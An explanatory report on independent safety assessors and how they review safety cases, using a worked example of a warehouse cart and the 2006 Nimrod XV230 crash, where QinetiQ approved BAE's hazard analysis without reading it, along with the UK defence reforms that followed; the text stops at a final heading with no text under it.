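# Independent safety assessors and the review of safety cases

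## What an independent safety assessor does

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in many British sectors, including defence and the railways, have a legal duty to produce one, as the safety consultant Peter Froome noted in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (2005). The people who write a safety case usually build, sell or run the system, and they want it approved. An independent safety assessor, who may be a person or a team, comes from outside that group and judges whether the case is sound. The assessor may test the assumptions behind the argument or merely confirm that the paperwork is in order, and either kind of review ends in a signed report.

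### A safety case in miniature

Suppose a company makes a driverless cart that moves pallets around warehouses, and a frozen-food firm wants to buy some. The maker claims in its safety case that the cart will not strike a person standing in its path. Its evidence is that the cart's sensor detects a person 2 metres ahead, and that the cart stopped within 1 metre in all 200 tests at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The maker enters "cart strikes pedestrian" in its hazard log, the project's record of each hazard and its controls, and marks the entry closed.

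The maker ran all 200 tests on dry concrete. In the longest test stop, the cart travelled 0.2 metres before the brakes took hold and 0.8 metres while braking. In the buyer's cold store, however, frost forms on the floor by the loading doors. On a floor with a third of the grip, braking takes three times the distance, 2.4 metres, so the cart needs 2.6 metres to stop. The test results are correct, but the cart could still hit someone it would have stopped for on dry concrete. The safety case depended on an unwritten assumption that the floor would be dry.

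According to Froome, the top-level argument of a safety case usually makes four claims: the requirements capture what "safe" means, the system meets them, the people in charge will keep it safe throughout its life, and the assumptions on which the case depends are valid. The cart's maker argued the second claim and left out the fourth. Froome adds that many real safety cases never state their argument, so the assessor has to work out what it is before examining it.

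### The assessor and the neighbouring roles

*What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guide by the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, a joint committee of four British professional bodies, defines the job as judging whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. For the cart, the assessor would consider whether the requirements cover the floors on which it has to stop in time. The assessor may read documents, interview staff, watch tests and run new analyses.

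The role entered British defence through an interim standard of 1991, which Froome drafted with a colleague, Robin Bloomfield. They modelled it on the health and safety department of the state electricity generator, whose staff scrutinised safety independently of the operating side, up to board level. Defence had no statutory regulator, so the new assessor was also meant to fill some of that gap. Late in the drafting, a steering committee changed the title from "assessor" to "auditor", and by Froome's account the scope of the job has confused people ever since. The abbreviation "ISA" adds to the confusion because the last letter may stand for assessor, auditor, adviser, assessment or assurance, according to the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015).

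An independent safety adviser helps a project with its safety work, such as choosing protective measures or drafting parts of the safety case. The working group's 2011 guide excludes this work from the assessor's role because people who give advice acquire an interest in its success. In practice, the two roles have overlapped. David (2012) told fellow assessors in *Challenges for MoD ISAs* that the reviewer appointed for the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 was in effect an adviser.

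A process auditor checks whether people followed their planned procedures. The Defence OME Safety Regulator's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) and Guidance Notes for OME Acquisition* (2019), which covers munitions and explosives, describes such an audit. The auditor sends out a questionnaire, the audited team fills it in and cites its evidence, they go through the answers together, and both sign the report. An audit can expose a safety programme that exists only on paper. It reveals less about whether the equipment is safe because, in Froome's words, "safety is fundamentally a property of the equipment, not the process". In defence, someone with the title "independent safety auditor" is supposed to assess as well as audit.

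An in-house reviewer works for the operator but outside the team that wrote the case. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what it expects of such reviewers in *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023). The regulator is a public authority that enforces safety law and can refuse permission.

| Role | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Can it stop the system? |
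|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety assessor | Usually the project, sometimes the contractor building the system | Whoever appoints it | No; the client may overrule it |
| Independent safety adviser | The supplier or project that wants help | The same client | No |
| Process auditor | The audited organisation, its customer or a regulator | Usually whoever orders the audit | Not by itself; it reports faults for others to correct |
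| In-house reviewer | The operator | The operator | Only if the operator's own rules say so |
| Regulator | The state, by statute | The state, or the industry through compulsory charges | Yes, within its legal powers |

A reviewer's power does not depend only on who pays it. ONR recovers the cost of its safety work from the nuclear industry, but a power station cannot choose another regulator. In 2023–24 ONR decided whether the safety justifications for running the Hartlepool and Heysham 1 reactors longer were acceptable.

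An assessor can influence a decision without having a veto. On European railways, a company planning a significant change must have an assessment body review its risk management. The company can reject the body's conclusions, but it must document and justify its disagreement, as Jovicic (2022) explains in *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*. Britain has kept much the same scheme. Where a change needs official authorisation, the rail regulator, ORR, accepts the company's declaration that the risks are under control unless ORR can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. A weak assessment may therefore go unnoticed until late in the process. The company normally picks the assessor, and it also decides whether the change is significant enough to need one. The assessor has no say in that second decision, though the regulator may check how the company reached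 it.

### Independence of organisation, money and thought

Standards tend to measure an assessor's independence by organisational separation. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. *Functional Safety Assessments*, by the control-systems maker Yokogawa, reproduces the table that sets the separation required at each level. SIL 1 requires only a separate person, SIL 2 a separate person or department, SIL 3 a separate department or organisation, and SIL 4 a separate organisation.

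A company's own unit may count as a "separate organisation" if it has its own management and resources, according to a note in the standard that Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* cites. A small firm may have to look outside the company even to find an independent person.

A committee reviewing Space Shuttle software found the organisation chart too crude a measure of independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* divides independence into three kinds. Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to someone outside the development programme and choose what to examine. Financial independence means that the programme does not control their budget. Technical independence means that they form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools, because a shared tool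 can cause reviewers and developers to miss the same error.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, so it was outside the Shuttle programme's management, but the programme partly funded its reviews. In the warehouse cart example, a separate company on a guaranteed fee might check the braking claim with the maker's own simulator, which assumes dry concrete. The company would be organisationally and financially independent but would repeat the maker's mistake. An engineer on the maker's staff who had once worked in a cold store might spot the problem quickly but hesitate to delay the sale.

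NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, the agency's current handbook page, requires all three kinds of independence. However, the US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its reviewers were from the developers, the later their findings arrived. Jovicic accepts that competence may matter more than full independence in railway specialities with few experts. That seems reasonable if the in-house expert can speak freely. As a practical test, Froome suggests asking whether a searching assessment helps or damages the assessor's career.

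### The British code of practice

The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) sets ten requirements for anyone who adopts it, whether or not they belong to a professional body. The requirements cover professional conduct, independence, competence, communication, proportionality, advice, integrity, the priority of safety, escalation, and planning.

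Assessors must be able to demonstrate competence for the particular system and, according to the guidance, should justify it in writing. One person seldom knows enough to judge a complex system, so a team may do the work under a lead assessor, typically a chartered engineer. Assessors should put in more effort where the risk is greater. Their formal reports must separate fact and evidence from opinion, and should leave out trivial points that would distract from the serious ones.

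The rule on advice is harder to follow. An assessor may explain what a standard means or describe good practice in general, but may not tell the project which design to choose or how to control a specific hazard. The cart's assessor can object that the tests do not cover frost, but if the assessor recommends a particular tyre, the next report will have to judge the assessor's own idea. Froome concedes that an assessor who calls something unacceptable without saying why is little use, so assessors must be allowed to give reasons for their objections.

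Assessors put safety first, ahead of the client's timetable, and should watch for pressure from their own employers as well as from clients. If the client rejects a safety judgement, the assessor must make "best endeavours" to ensure that the people responsible for the system's safety know the consequences. Where appropriate, this means going to the safety authority, though the client can still choose not to act.

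The terms of the contract therefore matter. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group tells buyers not to make payment conditional on the client accepting the report's conclusions, and not to penalise an assessor who takes a concern to higher management. Conversely, Froome observes that a project may keep a poor assessor for fear that a dismissal would look like interference.

The code may work against its purpose by asking assessors to keep subjective opinions out of their findings, on the ground that they cannot adequately defend them. A suspicion that the floor matters is harder to defend than a finding that a signature is missing, at least until somebody has done the work to support it, so assessors may leave it out.

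### Checking that a case is complete, and challenging it

A completeness check confirms that the required documents exist, agree with one another and carry the right signatures. For the cart, the reviewer finds the test report, confirms that it covers all 200 planned tests, matches the software version, and sees that the hazard log entry cites the report. This check would catch a test report for last year's brakes, but the reviewer could finish it without learning where the cart will run.

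In a challenge, the assessor starts from the accident and asks what would have to be true for the cart to hit someone even though all these documents are correct. The assessor compares the test conditions with the description of the buyer's site, visits the cold store, sees the frost and does the calculation. The assessor then records a formal objection, called a finding, that the maker has not shown the cart can stop on a frosted floor.

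NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) makes a related distinction for software between verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements, and validation, which checks whether it solves the right problem. Validation includes checking whether the product's makers "use the proper system assumptions". A completeness check is weaker than either, because it can be done without examining the product. Jovicic likewise separates "standard based checks" from the railway assessor's task, which is to make a professional judgement on whether the system can meet its safety requirements.

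After raising the objection, the assessor has to check that the maker's response resolves it. The maker could test on frost, or halve the cart's speed, which would cut the stopping distance on the frosted floor to about 0.7 metres. It could also add a sentence saying that the buyer will keep the floor dry. That sentence would let someone mark the finding closed without removing the frost, so the assessor would need to check that the buyer had a way of clearing it and that it worked.

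Since a signature looks the same after either kind of review, five questions help to tell them apart, for an aircraft or a dam as much as for a cart:

- Who chose the reviewer, and who paid?
- What did the reviewer actually read?
- What did the reviewer test or calculate independently, and what did they take from the developer?
- Which assumption did the system's safety turn on, and did anyone examine it?
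- What became of the objection: did it lead to a change or to new evidence, did someone overrule it and give reasons, or did someone just mark it closed?

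## Nimrod XV230: an adviser that signed without reading

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF) caught fire over southern Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

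### The fire

Nimrod XV230 was on a surveillance flight and had just refuelled in mid-air from an RAF tanker. Eleven minutes later, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had burned through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. They last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

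An RAF board of inquiry spent seven months investigating the physical cause of the crash. It had photographs of the crash site and some recording equipment, but almost no wreckage. In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine how the ministry had looked after the fleet's safety and who was responsible for any failures. The UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) contains his findings, and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary of them. *Normalisation of Deviance*, a review in the London Review of Books, notes that some of his staff were on loan from the ministry but says the conclusions, which named the people at fault, left no doubt about the inquiry's independence.

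The board and Haddon-Cave agreed that the fire began in a "dry bay", a compartment that lies beside a fuel tank but should contain no fuel. A duct carrying hot air from the engines ran through this bay. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the pipes were at 400 degrees. He added that the crew could not reach the site of the fire and that it had no automatic fire suppression. He thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

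The danger had built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air duct, known as the cross-feed, in about 1969. British Aerospace added a supplementary cooling pack, with its own hot ducting, in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Both companies' aircraft businesses later became part of BAE Systems, so when BAE took on the safety case it was examining its own predecessors' designs.

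### The safety case, 2001 to 2005

BAE started work in April 2001, when the Nimrod had been in service for more than thirty years. In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The work lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Review that the London Review of Books quotes. BAE carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team was responsible for the third. This team managed the fleet within the ministry and was the customer of both companies.

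BAE was supposed to grade the risk of each hazard and give evidence for its controls. But by the end of its two phases, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk grade. Some hazards were in both groups. Many entries contained only a vague recommendation for "further work".

Both groups included H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, the hazard that destroyed XV230. In his summary, Haddon-Cave describes the rest of BAE's work as also full of errors of fact, analysis and risk grading, and blames poor planning and haste.

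BAE also worked on the safety case without the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had taken part and that very few people there knew the document existed. A contributor to an aviation forum, who wrote as one of the aircrew and signed as Ed, said it ran to almost 2,000 pages. Ed complained that engineers at BAE and in the project team had made assumptions about how crews used the aircraft's systems, and in places had relied on warnings and fire suppressants that the aircraft did not have. Ed admitted to having seen little of the document, so the post is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Haddon-Cave's finding that the safety case did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

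BAE presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. Its representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task and that the customer could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. In his 2017 speech he said that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The Review's summary says that QinetiQ signed after the meetings, which would have given it some time to look at the reports.

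The project team's leader told the inquest in 2008 that his team and BAE had categorised the hazards at a meeting in August 2004, according to a BBC report that a contributor reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He accepted that they had missed a chance to identify the risk because of a mistake in the hazard assessment. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the time of the inquest.

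In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. The duct was part of the cooling pack system, which later ignited the fuel in XV230. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". At the least, it gave the people working on the safety case a new reason to look at H73.

Instead, the project team graded the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". The team's safety manager, a civilian whom Haddon-Cave considered too inexperienced for the job, assessed hazards himself. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the Review called his work "slapdash" and found that he covered up his mistakes when he realised he had overlooked important matters. The new grade arguably made the safety case worse. An open, unclassified entry would have warned later readers that the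 work was unfinished, whereas "tolerable" suggested that somebody had studied the risk and found it acceptable.

### What QinetiQ did

An independent adviser should have been the person most likely to notice all this. Of the failures for which Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the first to affect the work was that it never clarified its role in four years. It might have been acting as adviser, process auditor or assessor, and each job would have needed different reading and different questions.

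During BAE's two phases, QinetiQ did not check that BAE was grading risks properly or that its reports contained evidence for the controls on each hazard. Both checks are basic tasks under any of the three descriptions. If QinetiQ had asked for the evidence on even a sample of hazards, it would have learned that much of it did not exist.

QinetiQ then sent someone without an adequate briefing to the critical handover meeting. According to the Review's summary, QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings and did not advise the project team properly. The lack of briefing made this likely, because someone who has not read the reports can ask whether the work is complete and accept the answer, but would not know to ask why H73 is still unclassified.

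Finally, QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and named two of its managers. The task manager ran the work and, The Independent reported, either signed off BAE's reports or approved their sign-off without reading them. The technical assurance manager was ultimately responsible for ensuring that QinetiQ signed nothing it should not, but this internal check also failed.

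QinetiQ raised no substantive objections for the project team to ignore or overrule. This differs from the failure people usually worry about with independent assessors, in which the client does not listen to them.

### What the reports would have shown

Even a completeness check would have stopped the sign-off. Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the hazards marked open or unclassified and reported that a large part of the work was missing. BAE's presentation succeeded because the people in the room relied on what they saw and heard.

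Reading the entries would have taken longer, but an engineer who did so would have found that H73, a potentially catastrophic fire hazard, had not been properly assessed. The engineer might then have asked what would happen if fuel reached the duct, and learned that the bay had no means of putting out a fire. The recommendation for "further work" would have led the engineer to ask who was going to do it and whether the fleet should keep flying in the meantime.

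To challenge the safety case properly, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the documents. Haddon-Cave described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal, and the RAF's heavy use of its ageing Nimrods from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. A reviewer who visited Kinloss could have asked the ground crew how often they found leaks, and the aircrew how often they refuelled in the air. Those questions could easily have led to another about where the fuel went when a tank overflowed.

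It is harder to say whether QinetiQ could have saved the aircraft by reading what it signed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. That conclusion covers the whole exercise, so it doesn't show that QinetiQ alone could have prevented the accident. When the project team later worked through the outstanding hazards, it still graded H73 tolerable, so it might also have ignored a letter from its adviser. But if QinetiQ had refused to sign, the team would have learned that BAE had misled it, and would have had to explain in writing why it was going ahead. If QinetiQ had then followed up the open hazards, it could have disputed the grade for H73 before anyone relied on it.

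### Why nobody stopped it

According to the Review's summary, the project team "failed properly to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit" the safety case. The phrase mixes advising with auditing, an old confusion in British defence, and leaves out assessment, which mattered most. The team needed to give QinetiQ, as adviser, terms of reference setting out what it had to examine and whom it should report to. Haddon-Cave held both the team and QinetiQ responsible, which was reasonable because QinetiQ could have asked for terms of reference at any point.

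The team was also a weak customer in other ways. It gave a relatively junior person the job of managing the safety case with little supervision, disregarded its own safety management plan and did not read BAE's reports carefully. Part of the reason was the pressure it was under. The ministry's logistics organisation had set out in 2000 to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Meanwhile, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq added to the Nimrod's workload, and delays to its replacement kept the old aircraft flying. Haddon-Cave writes in chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, that the team's leader felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed the tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the leader's failures but did not excuse them.

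A pseudonymous critic in the forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)* offers another reason why QinetiQ's staff may have been unsure of their standing. In 1993, the critic writes, the military test centre at Boscombe Down, which later became part of QinetiQ, called a new version of the Chinook helicopter "positively dangerous" and advised against its release. Procurement officials released it anyway. If officials treated such advice this way, advisers may have come to expect that it would have little effect. That could explain why an adviser would write a timid report, but not why one would sign documents without reading them.

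BAE's concealment was a separate, serious cause. The task leader did not admit to the large gaps in the analysis. According to The Independent, another manager was willing to let the customer receive "a deliberately misleading impression" of how complete the work was. Haddon-Cave blamed BAE's chief airworthiness engineer most, who in his view cared most about delivering impressive-looking reports on time. He accepted that BAE had lulled the project team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security, but he still criticised both, because a reviewer is there in case the supplier is wrong or not candid.

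Commercial ties are harder to weigh. In chapter 25 Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry deal with flaws in the "bilateral and triangular relationships" among itself, BAE and QinetiQ. All three had reasons to stay on good terms. BAE's chief airworthiness engineer hoped the Nimrod work would raise his standing and bring the company new business, so he had a motive to present the work as a success.

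QinetiQ had been part of the ministry until the government privatised it, and it still depended heavily on the ministry for work. The Register (2007), a technology news site, reported that the ministry awarded most of this work without competition. One agreement, running until 2028, was worth up to £5.6 billion to QinetiQ, which had to keep test sites and firing ranges open. Members of Parliament saw a risk to QinetiQ's impartiality, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* called for active monitoring of the "firewalls" meant to protect the independence of its advice.

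A company with that much at stake might well hesitate to upset its main customer. It might equally feel secure enough to speak plainly, because the ministry had few alternatives to QinetiQ's test ranges. Haddon-Cave's findings against QinetiQ concern laxity and compliance, and his summary mentions no instruction to approve the safety case and no threat to QinetiQ's contracts. The commercial relationship probably made it easier for QinetiQ to sign, but the evidence that it caused the signature is weaker than the evidence on the missing role or on BAE's conduct.

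The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" affected all three organisations. The aircraft had flown successfully for thirty years, so the people working on the safety case assumed that their task was to write down what everyone already knew. In Haddon-Cave's view, this turned the work into a paperwork exercise. It also made leaving a hazard open, or reviewing the safety case without reading the reports, look like a harmless lapse in paperwork.

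A good assessor could have pointed out that the belief was an inherited claim, a safety claim carried over from earlier years without anyone showing that it still held. Both the aircraft and its use had changed since 1969. By 2001 it had flown with the permanent refuelling equipment for only about twelve years, and from the late 1990s the RAF was working an older fleet harder than before. Most of the thirty-year record predated these changes. The record was also less clean than people supposed, because the aircraft had a history of leaks.

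Of these causes, the undefined role seems to have been the easiest to fix at the time. It is hard to instruct people out of optimism about a familiar aircraft, or to stop a supplier from trying to hide something. But if the contract had required QinetiQ to read every report and comment on every open hazard, even a reviewer who thought the exercise pointless would have produced the crucial information.

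### The companies' replies

On the day the Review appeared, BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* includes both statements. BAE was right only in that most of the wreckage was gone and investigators could only rank the possible sources of fuel. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, and the missing wreckage had no bearing on the state of BAE's hazard list.

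BAE went further in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. It acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures during the safety review, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. Haddon-Cave had also questioned the company's ethical culture and found that it deliberately kept the gaps from its customer, but BAE did not mention the concealment.

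QinetiQ appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to oversee an investigation. In its announcement, *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ* (2009), the company said it had suspended on full pay the two employees named in the Review and had given all its airworthiness advisory projects an extra reporting line. According to GovConWire (2010), a trade news site, Nelson was to assess the weight of the criticisms and recommend how QinetiQ could make its safety work independent and effective.

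In April 2010 QinetiQ accepted Nelson's principal findings and created the post of Group Safety Director. Its chairman said that Nelson had found substantial improvements since 2004 but that more were needed. QinetiQ had chosen Nelson to judge its conduct, though he came from outside the industry and had a clearly defined task. QinetiQ did not dispute the finding that it had signed without reading, either when it announced his appointment or in its April 2010 statement.

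The ministry accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement welcoming the decision. The reforms included a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

### Did the decline begin in 1998?

Haddon-Cave traced the ministry's problems to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, which led to years of savings and reorganisation. He found that, as a result, the ministry gave less priority to managing airworthiness, or whether aircraft are fit to fly. He singled out the two officers who ran defence logistics between 1999 and 2004 for significant criticism.

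An unsigned essay, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, disputes the date, arguing that the decline began with a policy that the RAF's supply and organisation branch developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. The essay says that this policy ran down the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s, that internal audits repeatedly warned senior officials about it, and that Haddon-Cave received the evidence but left it out. It also partly defends the leader of the Nimrod project team, on the grounds that he should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date, and that he did more than they had by commissioning one at all.

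Haddon-Cave's own evidence supports some of this. Chapter 13 of the Review quotes from a report on the Nimrod fleet by an RAF review team, which started work in 1997 and delivered the report on 24 July 1998. The report described low staffing, declining experience and crews trying to keep up their old level of activity with fewer serviceable aircraft, and it noted that flight safety surveys over the previous two years had found the same. It warned of a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and the demands on the fleet. The Strategic Defence Review could not have caused conditions that RAF inspectors were already reporting in about 1996. The ministry's response also suggests that indifference to such warnings was not new. Notes of a meeting in September 1998 dismiss the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

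None of this shows that the decline began in 1987. To confirm that, a reader would need to see the policy and the audits that followed it, and connect them to the Nimrod. If the forum critic described the 1993 Chinook episode correctly, officials were overriding safety advice well before 1998, but the episode concerns one decision about a different aircraft. The essay's defence of the team leader also depends on the duty to keep a safety case having existed earlier than September 2002, the date Haddon-Cave gave for the requirement for military aircraft.

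There is also good evidence that matters became worse after 1998. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility. A former senior officer told the inquiry that under the Chief Engineer of 1997 to 1999 "you had to be on top of airworthiness", but that by 2004 an ambitious officer had to be on top of the budget. This is one person's recollection, but that person had seen both periods, and the account is consistent with the cuts to posts and audits.

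Most likely, the strain began before 1998 and the later cuts and reorganisations made it much worse. If Haddon-Cave meant that it began in 1998, he was therefore wrong, but he was right that the years when BAE and QinetiQ worked on the safety case were especially bad. An earlier date would spread the blame to the officials who ran the system before 1999, but it would not change the findings on QinetiQ, because those rest on what its staff did between 2001 and 2004.

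## How British defence changed the assessor's terms after Nimrod

The Ministry of Defence replied to the Nimrod Review on 16 December 2009, seven weeks after Haddon-Cave published it. It announced a new regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). Two years later it issued model terms for independent safety auditors, the defence name for assessors. An auditor working to those terms would know what the job was, whereas QinetiQ had not established this in four years on the Nimrod. However, the project that wants its equipment approved still usually chooses and pays the auditor.

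### What the ministry accepted and rejected

The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament that the plan was the most radical reform of airworthiness procedures "since military aviation began", as Haddon-Cave noted when he welcomed it. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, from the MAA External Audit Panel's 2012 audit of the new regulator, lists Ainsworth's reply to each recommendation. He accepted 80, but 16 of those only "in principle", which sometimes meant a substantial change.

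Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own every aircraft's safety case and the ministry to stop outsourcing the writing to industry. Ainsworth instead decided that once an aircraft was in service, its safety case would belong to the "duty holders", the people responsible for managing the risk to life from flying it. The MAA would check the first version and audit the case from then on. This probably improved on the recommendation, because a regulator that owned the safety cases would have been auditing its own documents. But the manufacturer would still supply the initial design safety case, so an auditor would have to test a case built on the maker's own account of its product.

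Ainsworth rejected four recommendations outright. One was to rename safety cases "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave hoped would remind people that they are about managing risk and discourage the "safe anyway" thinking behind the Nimrod case. Ainsworth replied that a new name would add confusion and that the ministry could achieve the aim without it. For aviation, the ministry did accept Haddon-Cave's definition of a safety case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. By 2019, however, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* again defined a safety case as an argument that the system is safe.

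He also refused to create a single professional body to set ethical standards for safety experts and accredit them. The ministry preferred to work with existing engineering institutions, which already had specialist safety groups. A single body might have been able to withdraw accreditation from someone who signed off reports without reading them. Without one, the main professional standard for assessors is a voluntary code of practice.

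The other two rejections matter less to assessors. Haddon-Cave had wanted to move the offices that authorise aircraft for service into the regulator, but the army, navy and air force each kept their own. The ministry also declined to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability".

### A regulator inside the ministry

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010 as the sole regulator of air safety across the three services. It writes the rules and audits the organisations that buy, maintain and fly military aircraft. Engineers in airworthiness posts can take a concern to it without going through their chain of command. Its head reports to the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of Defence, so the MAA is outside the project teams and the flying commands but still inside the ministry.

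The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has less financial independence than Haddon-Cave recommended. He had asked for ring-fenced money and staff, but the ministry gave the MAA a budget through its ordinary planning process. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel found that the regulator had never been fully staffed.

### The model terms of 2011

After the loss of XV230, the ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), set up a working group to examine how it managed safety. The group concluded that auditors' "roles, level of independence and scope of involvement" were inconsistent. Project teams generally engaged the auditors, and nobody analysed their findings for lessons for other projects. The group called for a study of auditors' roles, funding, appointment, reporting and effectiveness. A consultancy had drafted the study by March 2009, seven months before the Review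 appeared.

The resulting guidance, DE&S (2011), contains a model statement of work, model terms of reference and answers to common questions. Projects can adapt the models, and several of the lists are marked "delete or extend as appropriate". The ministry had issued an earlier guide to contracting auditors in June 2004, while BAE and QinetiQ were still working on the Nimrod safety case. Nobody defined QinetiQ's role despite that guide, so there was reason to doubt that new guidance alone would be enough.

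The model terms first address the failure that Haddon-Cave identified. An auditor should always have written and approved terms of reference, which the customer should preferably draw up before placing the contract. DE&S also advises projects to stop using the ambiguous abbreviation "ISA". The auditor may examine the project team and the military users as well as the contractor. On the Nimrod, this would have included the team's own decision to grade the fire hazard "tolerable". The auditor has no right to enter another company unless the contract grants it.

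The contract should name the auditor or, for a team, at least its leader. This makes it harder for a firm to win the work by offering its experts and then send someone else. DE&S prefers a team for most projects, partly because members can check one another's work. They need to understand safety analysis, auditing and the particular technology, and to have suitable personal qualities, such as integrity and skill at interviewing.

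The model contract also requires a written report on each safety document the auditor receives for review, and a log that tracks every issue until it is resolved. These two requirements would have been the hardest for QinetiQ to meet without opening BAE's reports.

The auditor may give general advice but not specific advice. DE&S defines general advice as what the auditor would tell "any broadly similar project". Its list of suitable subjects includes which standards apply, how to structure a safety argument, and "specific technology and the consequences of technology choices". Advice on that last subject comes close to telling a project what to buy, so the distinction is less clear than the definition suggests.

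The assessor's reports go to the contractor and the ministry's project manager at the same time, so neither can ask for a softer version before the other has seen the original. The duty holders are not on the distribution list, although they accept the risk of operating the equipment.

An auditor has "the right and duty" to raise serious concerns with the project team or the contractor, even on matters outside the agreed scope. If neither resolves the concern, the auditor should take it to the relevant authorities and the safety management office for that type of equipment. The office can offer informal help if the auditor and the contractor cannot agree, but the project team still decides what to do.

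The last of the main terms is that the auditor has no executive authority, so the auditor gives a second opinion and the customer remains fully responsible for safety. At hazard meetings the auditor watches to see whether competent people are following a sound procedure, and takes no part in the decisions. Yet a project may also ask the auditor to sign "key safety decisions and assumptions". A later reader could easily take that signature for approval, as people had with QinetiQ's.

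### Auditing the process and evaluating the evidence

In 2011, ship projects had to appoint an auditor unless the risk or complexity was low, while the rules for land equipment only recommended one for riskier or more complex projects. The military aviation rules divided the work between an independent safety auditor, who checked whether people had followed the safety plan, and an independent technical evaluator, who analysed the evidence in the safety case. Both were compulsory for systems in the higher risk classes.

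On the Nimrod, the auditor's job would have covered the ungraded hazards, and the evaluator's job the danger of fuel reaching the hot duct. Dividing the work lets a project give each job to someone with the right skills, since a good auditor may know little about fuel systems. But much then depends on what the project asks the evaluator to analyse.

The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5012*, keeps both roles. Under it, one person owns the safety assessment for an aircraft type, usually the type airworthiness authority, the engineer in the project team who is accountable for the design. The owner must arrange for a technical evaluator and an auditor to review the assessment, and decides whether the evaluator counts as an expert in the subject.

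### Who hires, pays and overrules the auditor

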